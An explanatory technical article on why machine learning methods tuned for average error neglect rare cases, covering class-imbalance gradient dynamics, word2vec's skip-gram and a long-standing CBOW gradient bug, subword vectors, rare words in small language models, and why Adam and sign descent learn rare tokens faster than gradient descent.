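# Training machine learning systems on rare cases: why methods that work on common, well-labelled cases can fail

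## What counts as a rare case, and why average error hides it

In machine learning, a computer learns a task from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. A developer starts with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and has a computer adjust those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large collection of training examples. The developer then usually judges the model by its average performance. A rare case is a type of input, output or situation that makes up a very small share of the training examples or of the cases the model is used on. A model can do very well on average and still get nearly every rare case wrong.

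There is no standard threshold for "rare". Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) surveyed research on language models (programs that learn to predict text) in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sort the literature by what is scarce: a language or dialect, a culture, a specialist subject, or a period of history. Something can also be rare in the data but common in use. For example, Amharic makes up very little of the text on the web but is the everyday language of millions of people.

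### Loss and gradient

In the plainest kind of training, every example carries a label, the correct answer for it. The model produces its own answer, and a formula turns the mismatch into a number, the error on that example. The loss is the number to make small. Usually it is the average of the errors over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters and ℓ₁ for the error on the first example. The gradient is the direction and size of the change to the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats, often for many passes through all the examples, called epochs. Since the loss is an average over the examples, the gradient is too, with each example's gradient weighted by 1/n.

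*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) compares minimizing the average error with minimizing the largest error on any single example, and gives three reasons why the average is popular. The gradient on a few randomly drawn examples is an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all of them, so each training step needs little computation. Many researchers also doubted that removing the last few training errors would help on new examples. And a single outlier can ruin a model fitted to the largest error. These are good reasons, but a small average error guarantees little about any particular example. Among a million examples, only an error rate below one in a million rules out any mistake.

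### The long tail

Word frequencies show how much of a dataset can consist of rare things. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The word at rank 10,000 should occur about seven times by the same rule. The fit is only approximate, but the shape is typical, with a few very common items and then a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the whole.

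Collecting more text does not remove the tail of rare words. In English, the number of distinct words grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6. A text a hundred times longer therefore has about six to sixteen times as many distinct words, and most of the additional ones are rare.

Photograph datasets also contain rare cases, even when the labels look simple. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, pointed out that the label "bird" covers many species, photographed from many angles, close up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of these combinations hardly ever occur. He modelled each label as a mixture of such subpopulations. For a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, he calculated that about 17% of the examples would be the only ones from their subpopulations,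 although ignoring any single one would barely change the average error.

### Two models and one average

Suppose 1,000 of a million examples are rare cases. Model A gets 1% of the common cases and all of the rare ones wrong. Model B gets 1.2% of the common cases and 10% of the rare ones wrong.

| | Errors on 999,000 common cases | Errors on 1,000 rare cases | Total errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
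| Model A | 9,990 | 1,000 | 10,990 | 1.10% |
| Model B | 11,988 | 100 | 12,088 | 1.21% |

Choosing by average error means choosing A, the model that fails every rare case. This is the right choice if all errors are equally harmful, because B gets 900 more rare cases right but makes 1,998 more errors on common ones. B becomes the better choice once an error on a rare case is more than about 2.2 times as harmful as an error on a common one. That threshold is easily met in medicine, where *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) argues that how common a condition is is a poor guide to how much it matters to catch it.

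TreeVul, a program that assigns security flaws in software to types, shows a similar gap. Its reported average accuracy was 73.1%, but *The Devil is in the Tails* (2023) found that it was 87.0% accurate on the six most common types and 60.6% accurate on the 107 rare ones. The average therefore overstated how well the program did on most of the types it was supposed to recognise.

Unlike TreeVul's rare types, rare cases in medical images often have no name in the dataset, so nobody can count them separately. A "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a dataset may not record which kind each image shows. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets within such labels.

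### How the average shapes training

The same weighting operates at every step of training. With 0.1% rare cases, the gradient is

gradient = 0.999 × (average gradient on common cases) + 0.001 × (average gradient on rare cases)

If the two averages are similar in size, the rare cases supply about a thousandth of the total. Azhir and colleagues overstate this as a general inequality, in which the rare contribution never exceeds the common contribution times the ratio of rare to common cases. The inequality holds only while the typical rare example produces a gradient no larger than that of the typical common one, and training changes this.

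With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient at the model's output is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A two-way classifier starts by giving every correct answer a probability of about 50%, so rare cases that make up 0.1% of the data contribute 0.1% of the total gradient, counting sizes and ignoring directions. Later, the model may give the correct answer 99% on common cases and still only 1% on rare ones, which raises the rare cases' share to about 9%. When the probability reaches 99.9% on common cases and is still 1% on rare ones, the share is about half.

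So rare cases do get their turn, but late. They can also get worse first. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when a small step of gradient descent lowers the loss on both classes of a two-class problem. Let α be the angle between the two classes' gradients and C the length of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's. The loss on the rare class falls only if

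1 + C · cos α > 0

When the two classes' gradients are equal in size, both classes can improve at almost any angle between them. With 60 common examples for each rare one, C starts near 60, and the angle must stay below about 91 degrees. If it is even slightly larger, each step that helps the common class harms the rare one. In the experiment at 60:1, recall on the common class (the share of its examples that the model labels correctly) rose to 100% within the first epoch, and recall on the rare class fell to zero. After about 200 epochs, the model trained by gradient descent had still not begun to learn the rare class. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same order of events in its experiments, with accuracy on the rare class falling to 0% before it recovers.

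Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, measured how long the delay lasts. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each, and cut one class to 50 pictures, about 0.11% of what remained. A common image network, ResNet-18, stayed near zero accuracy on that class for about 60 epochs. Reaching 90% accuracy on the rare class took 292% longer than reaching 90% overall. The extra time fell to 164% with 500 pictures, 113% with 1,500 and zero with 4,000. Larger networks needed less extra time. These accuracies were measured on the training pictures, so they show when the network fitted those pictures but not how well it would recognise new ones.

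Using average accuracy to decide when to stop training can end it too early for the rare class. In a two-class version with about 3% rare examples, overall accuracy passed 99% after 100 epochs, but accuracy on the rare class took 140 epochs to pass 99%. The run stopped at 100 epochs had a much higher loss on the rare class than the one stopped at 140. Bachoc and colleagues also trained a network on the majority alone and then continued on all the data. The parameters then moved by only 0.6% of their overall size, but this took 469 epochs because the gradients in that region are tiny.

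Rarity alone does not determine the delay. In the same study, the extra time was 416% for high-income women in a census dataset and 45% for bluish pictures in a set of satellite images, though each group made up about 3% of its dataset. The datasets and networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the conclusion of Francazi and colleagues that the ratio between the gradients governs learning, and that the ratio between the numbers of examples is a good guide to the gradient ratio only at the beginning of training. This matters for the standard corrections, re-sampling and re-weighting, which the section on photographs discusses.

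### Three things that can be scarce

Longer training would overcome the delay if the rare examples were plentiful and correct, but there are often too few to learn from. When training draws random batches of 256 from data with 0.1% rare cases, fewer than one batch in four contains a rare case, and a gradient based on one or two examples is noisy. Feldman describes a deeper problem with a single example. It may represent a kind of case that will recur or an outlier that will not, and the learner cannot tell which from the data.

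Trustworthy labels can be scarce too. If somebody mislabels one of a thousand pictures of sparrows, comparing it with the other 999 reveals the error, but a wrong label on the only picture of its kind can't be caught this way. Feldman adds that in most benchmark datasets the wrong labels are mainly on atypical examples, where they are hardest to find.

Lastly, there are too few observed events to check the result against. A random test set of 10,000 would hold about ten of the rare cases in the example above, and model B, which fails a tenth of them, would have about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Testing becomes more limited as failures get rarer, which the section on unobserved failure rates covers in detail.

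The nine cases that follow cover all three shortages, in systems ranging from word vectors to chatbots. They were chosen for contrast rather than at random, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

### Rare birds and strangers' birthdays

Equally rare cases can differ in whether a model could get them right without having seen them. An unusual bird still has a beak and feathers, so a model that has learned to detect these on sparrows and pigeons can use them on a species it has seen once or never. *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, 2022) gives a mathematical version of this for simplified data with common and rare subcategories. A learner succeeds on such data if and only if it identifies the right features, and the common subcategories help it find them.

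A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it has seen. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and all of them look equally plausible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary because no rule determines them. They contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from the rules of arithmetic even if nobody has written that comparison down. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open language model of the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

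A model can get an answer wrong even when it could have inferred the right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although finding the correct answer, 1, only requires counting letters. Errors like this point to a problem with the model or its training, whereas a wrong birthday may only mean that the model lacked the fact.

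In many real cases, only some of what matters can be inferred from common cases. Azhir and colleagues describe a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after she took a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. Her doctors came to suspect a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's early-warning system, which had been trained mostly on lung failure due to sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, never raised an alert. They attribute this to the frequency weighting, though they did not test that explanation. Part of what the system missed could be inferred from common cases, since dangerously low oxygen looks much the same whatever the cause. But more records of pneumonia would not have revealed the link to the antibiotic.

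## Word2vec: skip-gram, CBOW and vectors for rare words

The first case is about words that appear only a few times in a text. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. Training puts words with similar uses near each other, so a program that has learned something about "restaurants" can apply it to "eateries". The vectors also capture some relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding the one for "small" often gives a vector whose nearest word is "smallest". Researchers test vectors with such puzzles, called analogies, or by comparing the closeness of two vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are.

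Word2vec needs no hand-labelled data, because the text itself contains the right answers. But a word that occurs ten times gives the model only ten contexts to learn from, however long the text is.

### Predicting the middle word or its neighbours

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways to learn word vectors. Both go through the text one word at a time and look at each word with its neighbours, for example the five words before it and the five after. Every word has an input vector v, which the model uses to predict other words, and an output vector u, which it uses to predict the word itself. People usually keep only the input vectors.

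CBOW, short for continuous bag-of-words, predicts the middle word from its neighbours. If there are m neighbours, c₁ to cₘ, it first averages their input vectors:

h = (1/m) · [v(c₁) + v(c₂) + … + v(cₘ)]

It then gives each word w in the vocabulary the probability

p(w | neighbours) = exp(u(w) · h) / Σⱼ exp(u(j) · h)

Here u(w) · h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The sum over j covers every word in the vocabulary. The name includes "bag" because the order of the neighbours makes no difference.

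Skip-gram works the other way round. It predicts each neighbour c separately from the middle word w:

p(c | w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σⱼ exp(u(j) · v(w))

In CBOW, the loss at one position is −log p for the correct middle word. In skip-gram it is the sum of −log p over all m neighbours.

Mikolov and colleagues trained skip-gram and CBOW on the same 320 million words. Skip-gram solved 55% of analogies about meaning (such as Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway), while CBOW solved 24%. CBOW did better on analogies about grammar, solving 64% to skip-gram's 59%. The researchers did not break these results down by word frequency, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for rare words.

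### The advice for infrequent words

Both formulas are slow to compute because they sum over the whole vocabulary, which can contain millions of words. In a second paper from 2013, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues compared two shortcuts for skip-gram.

Hierarchical softmax arranges the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree. The model reaches a word through a series of left-or-right choices, and the word's probability is the product of their probabilities. In a balanced tree of a million words, computing this probability takes about 20 choices instead of a sum of a million terms. The tree in word2vec gives common words shorter paths, which saves more time.

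Negative sampling replaces the prediction with an easier task, telling the real neighbour c from k random words n₁ to nₖ. Training maximises

log σ(u(c) · v(w)) + log σ(−u(n₁) · v(w)) + … + log σ(−u(nₖ) · v(w))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The paper recommends 5 to 20 random words for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones.

The page for Google's *word2vec*, the software that implements these methods, describes skip-gram as slower but better for infrequent words, and CBOW as fast. It recommends hierarchical softmax for infrequent words, and negative sampling for frequent words and for short vectors. It gives no measurements to support this advice. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever made the related claim in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) that skip-gram gives better vectors when there is little text.

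There is some indirect evidence that hierarchical softmax works better for rare words. In the second paper, Mikolov and colleagues also learned vectors for phrases such as "Toronto Maple Leafs", which are generally rarer than single words. With frequent words thinned out, as described below, hierarchical softmax solved 47% of the phrase analogies and negative sampling with 15 random words solved 42%. On single-word analogies, hierarchical softmax solved 55% and negative sampling 61%. They also looked up the nearest neighbours of some infrequent phrases. For "Vasco de Gama", negative sampling gave "Lingsugur", a town in India, and hierarchical softmax gave "Italian explorer", which is correct except for the nationality.

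One possible reason is that hierarchical softmax has an output vector for each branching point in the tree, shared by many words, rather than a separate one for each word. With negative sampling, a rare word's output vector is trained only when that word is the target or is drawn at random as a negative example. The paper did not test this explanation.

### Throwing away most of the common words

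The software also discards many occurrences of common words before training, a step called sub-sampling. Seeing "France" next to "Paris" is informative, but seeing "the" is much less so because almost every word occurs near it. The vector of "the" also hardly changes after several million examples. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017) write in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* that counting every occurrence equally would overfit the most frequent words and underfit the rest.

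If a word makes up a fraction f of the text, each of its occurrences is discarded with probability

P(discard) = 1 − √(t/f)

where t is a threshold, often 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text is therefore kept √(0.00001/0.05) of the time, or about 1.4%. A word at or below the threshold is always kept. Before sub-sampling, the first word is 5,000 times as common as a word exactly at the threshold. Afterwards it is about 71 times as common. The formula narrows the gaps between common words without changing their order, but it does nothing to separate a word seen ten times from one seen a thousand times in a large corpus, because both are below the threshold.

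Sub-sampling frequent words is a form of re-sampling, and it also shortens training. With negative sampling and five random words, training on a billion words of news took 14 minutes instead of 38, and accuracy on single-word analogies rose from 59% to 60%. Accuracy rose more with hierarchical softmax, from 47% to 55% on single words and from 19% to 47% on phrases. The second 2013 paper presents sub-sampling as a clear improvement for rare words. The phrase results fit that claim, although the paper does not break down its scores by word frequency.

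### How often a rare word's vector changes

With the same context window, skip-gram and CBOW update a rare word's input vector equally often, although a common argument for skip-gram is that it makes more use of each occurrence. Suppose a word occurs 10 times, always with 5 neighbours on each side. Skip-gram uses the word to predict all 10 neighbours at each occurrence, so the word's input vector receives 100 gradients in one pass through the text. CBOW uses the word as an input whenever one of its neighbours is in the middle of the window. This also happens 10 times per occurrence, so the vector is again updated 100 times.

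The difference is in the size of the updates. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derived them step by step. If η is the learning rate, a number that sets how far each step goes, they are

skip-gram: v(w) ← v(w) − η · g(c), once for each neighbour c

CBOW: v(w) ← v(w) − η · (1/m) · g

In skip-gram, g(c) is the gradient from predicting one neighbour, and it is applied in full to the middle word's vector. In CBOW, g is the gradient for the average h. Each of the ten neighbours contributes a tenth of that average, so each neighbour's vector receives the same update, a tenth of g. The 100 CBOW updates therefore have the combined weight of 10 full gradients.

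These counts assume the window is always full width. The original software picks the width at random, from one to five words on each side, which reduces the average number of updates to 60 for both methods. The average combined weight stays at 10 for CBOW and falls to 60 for skip-gram.

Tutorials usually explain skip-gram's advantage by saying that CBOW's averaging blurs rare words. Suppose "axolotl" occurs in a sentence about a vet examining its gills. CBOW predicts "gills" from ten words together, including "axolotl", and the prediction may depend mostly on "vet" and "examining". Skip-gram predicts "gills" from "axolotl" alone, and the vector for "axolotl" receives the full correction.

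This explanation is plausible, but neither of the 2013 papers tested it. The division by ten applies to common words as well as rare ones, and a higher learning rate can make up for some of it. Averaging may help if ten neighbours together give a less noisy prediction than one word alone. If averaging is to blame, CBOW should be worse on rare words even when the software computes it correctly, which the popular software failed to do for years.

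### A missing division

İrsoy, Benton and Stratos found in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (2021) that the usual implementations of CBOW average the neighbours' vectors correctly when making the prediction, but then leave out the factor 1/m and give every neighbour the full gradient g. The error was in Google's original program, the popular Python library Gensim, and the default settings of fastText, a later library from Facebook. Some users had already reported it to the maintainers of Gensim and fastText.

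For the word seen ten times, the faulty program makes 100 full-sized updates, while the correct one makes 100 updates a tenth as large. The bug therefore moves the input vectors too much. Lowering the learning rate does not fix this, because the output vectors already receive gradients of the right size and would then move too slowly. The size of the error also varies from one position to the next, because the window width varies at random.

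İrsoy and colleagues calculated how far the faulty direction is from the correct one. If every vector's gradient has the same length, then for m neighbours and k random words the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

cos = (m² + k + 1) / √[(m³ + k + 1) · (m + k + 1)]

With m = 5 and k = 5 this is 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. A small enough step in the faulty direction still reduces the loss, so training appeared to work, which may be why the bug went unnoticed for so long. A standard check would have revealed the bug by changing one parameter slightly and comparing the resulting change in loss with the calculated gradient.

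To see how much the bug mattered, they wrote their own program, kōan, with both the faulty and the corrected versions of CBOW. They trained vectors of 300 numbers on all of Wikipedia, with five passes through the text, five random words per prediction and windows of up to five words on each side. They dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times.

To test vectors for rare words, they used a Stanford dataset of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score measures how well the ranking of the pairs by vector closeness matches the human ranking, with 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. They randomly split the pairs into a development half, for choosing settings, and a test half.

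| Program and method | Development half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Gensim, skip-gram | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| Gensim, faulty CBOW | 43.2 | 38.1 |
| kōan, skip-gram | 44.9 | 43.8 |
| kōan, faulty CBOW | 48.6 | 39.9 |
| kōan, corrected CBOW | 49.0 | 45.5 |

On the test half, the correction moved CBOW from 3.9 points below kōan's skip-gram to 1.7 points above it. Across all five word tests, skip-gram averaged 66.0, faulty CBOW 64.7 and corrected CBOW 68.9. On a practical task, finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, Gensim's CBOW scored 84.4 and corrected CBOW 87.8, close to skip-gram's 88.2. The correction made no consistent difference on other language tasks. Skip-gram took more than three times as long to train as CBOW.

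### What is left of the textbook claim

The evidence on rare words is weaker than the test-half scores alone suggest. On the development half, even faulty CBOW beat kōan's skip-gram, by 3.7 points. Its score then dropped by 8.7 points on the test half, though the split was random. Corrected CBOW was only 0.6 points ahead of Gensim's skip-gram, and even a difference of one or two points means little on a test this unstable. It is safer to conclude that CBOW and skip-gram are about equally good here.

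Even the faulty CBOW did not always do worse than skip-gram on rare words. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) ran the original word2vec program, including the bug, on the same rare-word dataset. Skip-gram and CBOW both scored 43. They used the program's default learning rates, which are twice as high for CBOW as for skip-gram.

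İrsoy and colleagues also gave CBOW an advantage by tuning the learning rate only for CBOW. They tried four rates and chose the one that did best on the development halves of the tests, which was 0.075 for the corrected version. For skip-gram they kept Gensim's default of 0.025 because it already gave good vectors, but the same tuning might have improved them.

A more basic limit is that the experiment excludes words seen fewer than ten times, which get no vector. It therefore doesn't test words seen only two or three times, for which each update matters most. The experiment also uses only one rare-word dataset, and the paper does not report how the scores vary with the number of occurrences.

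With an uncorrected program, skip-gram is often the safer choice, though it takes longer to train. But these results give little reason to think that predicting the neighbours is inherently better for rare words than predicting the middle word. Corrected CBOW still averages its neighbours and does about as well as skip-gram, so averaging seems unlikely to do serious damage, at least for words seen ten times or more. Whether skip-gram has an inherent advantage for rarer words, or in small collections of text, is still an open question.

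More text helped more than the choice between the two methods. When İrsoy and colleagues trained longer vectors on C4, a much larger collection of web text, corrected CBOW's score on the test half rose from 45.5 to 54.8. Mikolov, the lead author of the 2013 papers, used CBOW in the 2017 paper. He and his colleagues trained it on 630 billion words of web text and reported a correlation of 0.58 (58 on the scale used here), but they did not include a skip-gram model for comparison.

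### Building a word from its pieces

In both methods, each word's input vector starts as random numbers and changes only when the word occurs, so nothing learned about "manage" or "managing" carries over directly to "micromanaging". Bojanowski and colleagues changed this by also giving vectors to pieces of words. They marked the beginning and end of each word and took every sequence of three to six characters. For "where", the sequences of three are "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>". The word's vector is the sum of the vectors of all its pieces, plus one for the whole word. The rest of the method is skip-gram with negative sampling.

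A rare word now benefits from every common word that shares a piece with it. The method can also build a vector for a word that never occurred in training. In examples picked by hand, it gave "micromanage" and "micromanaged" as the nearest neighbours of "micromanaging", while ordinary skip-gram gave "defang" and "internalise".

On the rare-word dataset, the score rose from 43 to 46, and to 47 when the model also built vectors for words missing from the training text. This gain is modest, given how much scores on that dataset can vary. The pieces did not help on a dataset of common English words, where the model scored 71, against 72 for skip-gram and 73 for CBOW.

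The experiment with less text is more convincing. Vectors built from pieces of words scored 45 on rare words after training on the first 1% of Wikipedia, while ordinary CBOW scored 43 after training on all of it. That CBOW was the faulty version, but the fault would hardly cancel out the advantage of a hundred times as much text.

Pieces of words mostly convey grammar. In Czech, where nouns and verbs have many endings, using them raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 53% to 78%. In German, accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 67% to 62%, though different piece lengths reduced such losses. The spelling of a word like "quince" doesn't indicate that it is a fruit, so a model can only learn this from sentences in which the word appears.

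### Rare words in language models

Language models also read text in pieces, called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. They adjust each token's vector to the sentence around it, so they have more information to use than word2vec. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested how well 16 small language models handle rare words. The models came from eight designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The training texts are public, so the researchers could count how often a word appeared in each model's training text.

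The test pairs correct sentences with versions in which a word has been exchanged. In the part called WordSwap, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%. The exchanged words in WordSwap are about equally frequent, so the model can't succeed just by preferring common words. Two other parts test grammar, for example by exchanging "sleep" with "sleeping" or a singular noun with its plural.

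A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the sentences and filtered them. For WordSwap, the filter replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick" and showed Llama one sentence from the training text that contained it. Llama then had to choose which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly, and the filter removed the items it got wrong. The scores therefore cover words whose meaning a far more capable model could work out from the training text.

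Average accuracy fell by 21 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest for the models trained on 10 million words, and by 16 points for those trained on 100 million. The drop was larger on WordSwap (32 and 29 points) and smaller on agreement between a noun and other words in the sentence (13 and 8 points). Most models still scored clearly above chance on words that appeared once in their training data.

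The models also differed more on rare words. Among those trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and the worst was about twice as wide on the rarest words as on the most common, and 3.8 times as wide on WordSwap. BLiMP, an established grammar test, mostly uses common words, so it misses much of this difference.

The models also learned a word better, on average, from the longer text than from the shorter one when it appeared the same number of times in both, probably because they had learned the surrounding words better. Showing the model a training sentence containing the tested word just before the test raised WordSwap accuracy by about 5 points for words seen fewer than eight times, but made results worse for more common words.

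Algayres and colleagues then trained the same model design with different kinds of token. With 10 million words of text, the model using whole words scored 72%, the one using about 16,000 word pieces scored 77%, and the one using single characters scored 82%. Characters helped with grammar, where the answer depends on endings such as "-ed" and "-s". On WordSwap, larger tokens generally did better, but not for words seen once. On those words, the whole-word model trained on 100 million words scored at chance, although the one trained on 10 million did not. The researchers suggest that a model of fixed size forgets single occurrences as the text grows, but they did not test this.

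All of these models were small, with roughly 125 to 150 million parameters. The texts were in English and contained a lot of transcribed speech, which has fewer rare words than writing. The results may not carry over to models trained on trillions of words. The comparison of tokens also used only one optimiser, Adam, and the choice of optimiser affects how well a model learns rare tokens.

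## Rare tokens and the choice of optimiser in language models

A language model predicts the next token, and some tokens are thousands of times as common as others. How quickly the model learns the rare ones depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent usually does much worse on language than the optimiser Adam, which developers use for almost all large language models. Some developers now train much of the model with a newer optimiser, Muon. Rare tokens seem to be part of the reason developers choose Adam and Muon.

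### One common token and one rare one

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately oversimplified model. Each token has one parameter w, which starts at 1 and should end at 0, and the error on that token is w²/2. The loss is an average over the text, so each token's error is weighted by its frequency π, and the gradient for its parameter is π · w.

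If a common token makes up 5% of the text and a rare one makes up 0.001%, their gradients at the start of training are 0.05 and 0.00001, a ratio of 5,000 to 1.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η:

w ← w − η · π · w

With η = 20, the common token's parameter reaches 0 in a single step. The rare token's parameter moves from 1 to 0.9998 in that step and needs about 3,500 steps to get halfway. A higher learning rate hardly helps, because above 40 the common token's parameter overshoots 0 by more at every step and training diverges.

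Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient and uses only its sign:

w ← w − η · sign(π · w)

Multiplying by a frequency never changes the sign, so π drops out. With η = 0.01, both parameters reach 0 in 100 steps. But the steps don't shrink near the right value, so the parameters can keep jumping back and forth across it unless the learning rate falls.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

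m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The numbers β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and set how far back the averages reach. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. (The full method also corrects for the averages starting at zero.) While the gradient is steady, m is close to g and √v is close to the size of g. The common token's step is then η · 0.05/0.05 and the rare token's is η · 0.00001/0.00001, so both equal η.

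Real training computes each gradient from a batch of text, and a rare token may be missing from most batches. Suppose a token produces a gradient g in a fraction q of batches and none in the rest. Over many batches, m averages q · g while √v is about √q · g, so Adam's average step is √q times the full one. A token that appears in one batch in 100 then moves about a tenth as fast as one that appears in every batch, compared with a hundredth as fast under plain gradient descent.

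### Splitting the loss by frequency

To see whether this happens in a real model, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches. They divided the tokens to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text, and tracked the loss on each group.

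Adam made progress on all ten groups, while SGD made little or none on the rarest. After 15,000 steps, SGD's loss on the rarest tenth of the text was still higher than before training. The pattern was similar on text not used in training. Rare tokens together make up a large share of the text, so slow progress on them also slows the fall in average loss.

The same thing happened with images. The researchers took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 pictures in each of ten classes, and added 10,240 classes of five pictures each by stamping small barcodes on copies. About half of the pictures now belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, but Adam learned both halves. When they trained on the barcoded pictures alone, where all classes were equally common, gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes were not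 too hard to learn.

The gap also appeared in larger image networks and even in a linear model with random inputs, so it does not require text or a language model's architecture. Sign descent did about as well as Adam on rare classes. Changing only the gradient's length helped less. Re-weighting the loss by 1/√π improved SGD, but the stronger weight 1/π did not help on every problem.

Dividing by the gradient also suits the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Kunstner and colleagues showed that once a linear model begins to classify examples correctly, the gradient and curvature for a class are both roughly proportional to its frequency. High curvature on common classes limits the learning rate to a value far too low for rare classes. Adam's division makes the steps relatively larger for rare classes, where the curvature is low.

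### The result in continuous time

Kunstner and colleagues proved their result for a simpler problem, in which each token always follows the same input and the inputs for different tokens are perpendicular, so learning one does not affect another. They also let the steps become infinitely small. Under gradient descent, the loss on a token after training time t then falls in proportion to

1 / (π · t)

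The token at 0.001% therefore needs 5,000 times as long as the token at 5% to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on π.

The proof covers sign descent rather than Adam, and the set-up favours sign descent because each input has its own parameters. The proof also excludes large steps, although a single huge step of gradient descent would solve this problem. In the proof, the loss on rare tokens never rises, whereas in the experiments it often rises before it falls.

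Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, extended the theory to a model that predicts each token from the one before it. Under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. For sign descent, the number of steps grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, and they estimate that this makes sign descent about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. Their predictions roughly matched experiments on web text. But sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when token frequencies fall off much faster than under Zipf's law.

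### Is rarity really the cause?

Some evidence counts against this explanation. It suggests that Adam can stay well ahead of SGD when all classes are equally common, and that SGD can keep up with Adam when they are not.

On balanced photographs, Kunstner and colleagues found little difference between Adam and SGD, even with a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. But Yushun Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Adam performed much better than SGD on vision transformers. They attribute Adam's advantage to the architecture, because curvature varies so much between the parts of a transformer that no single learning rate suits them all. Rare tokens could also contribute to the advantage in language models, since they too make curvature uneven.

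SGD can also match Adam on ordinary text. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64 or 1,024 sequences. With large batches, SGD did worse than Adam on every frequency group, and the gap was widest on rare tokens. With small batches and careful tuning, SGD matched Adam, including on rare tokens, although the text was just as unbalanced. In a run with a billion parameters and batches of 16, SGD did better than Adam.

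Part of the explanation may be the number of steps. For the same amount of text, batches of 64 allow 16 times as many steps as batches of 1,024, and the handicap in the simple model applies to progress per step. Kunstner and colleagues also found that gradient descent eventually fits every class in their linear model. Srećković and colleagues point to noise as well. For sign descent on batches of B examples, the average step is

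η · erf(√(B/2) · g/σ)

where g is the true gradient, σ is the noise in a single example's gradient, and erf is a function that rises almost in a straight line from 0 and levels off at 1. Small batches weaken this step because the sign is often wrong. SGD's average step is η · g at any batch size, so small batches cost it less.

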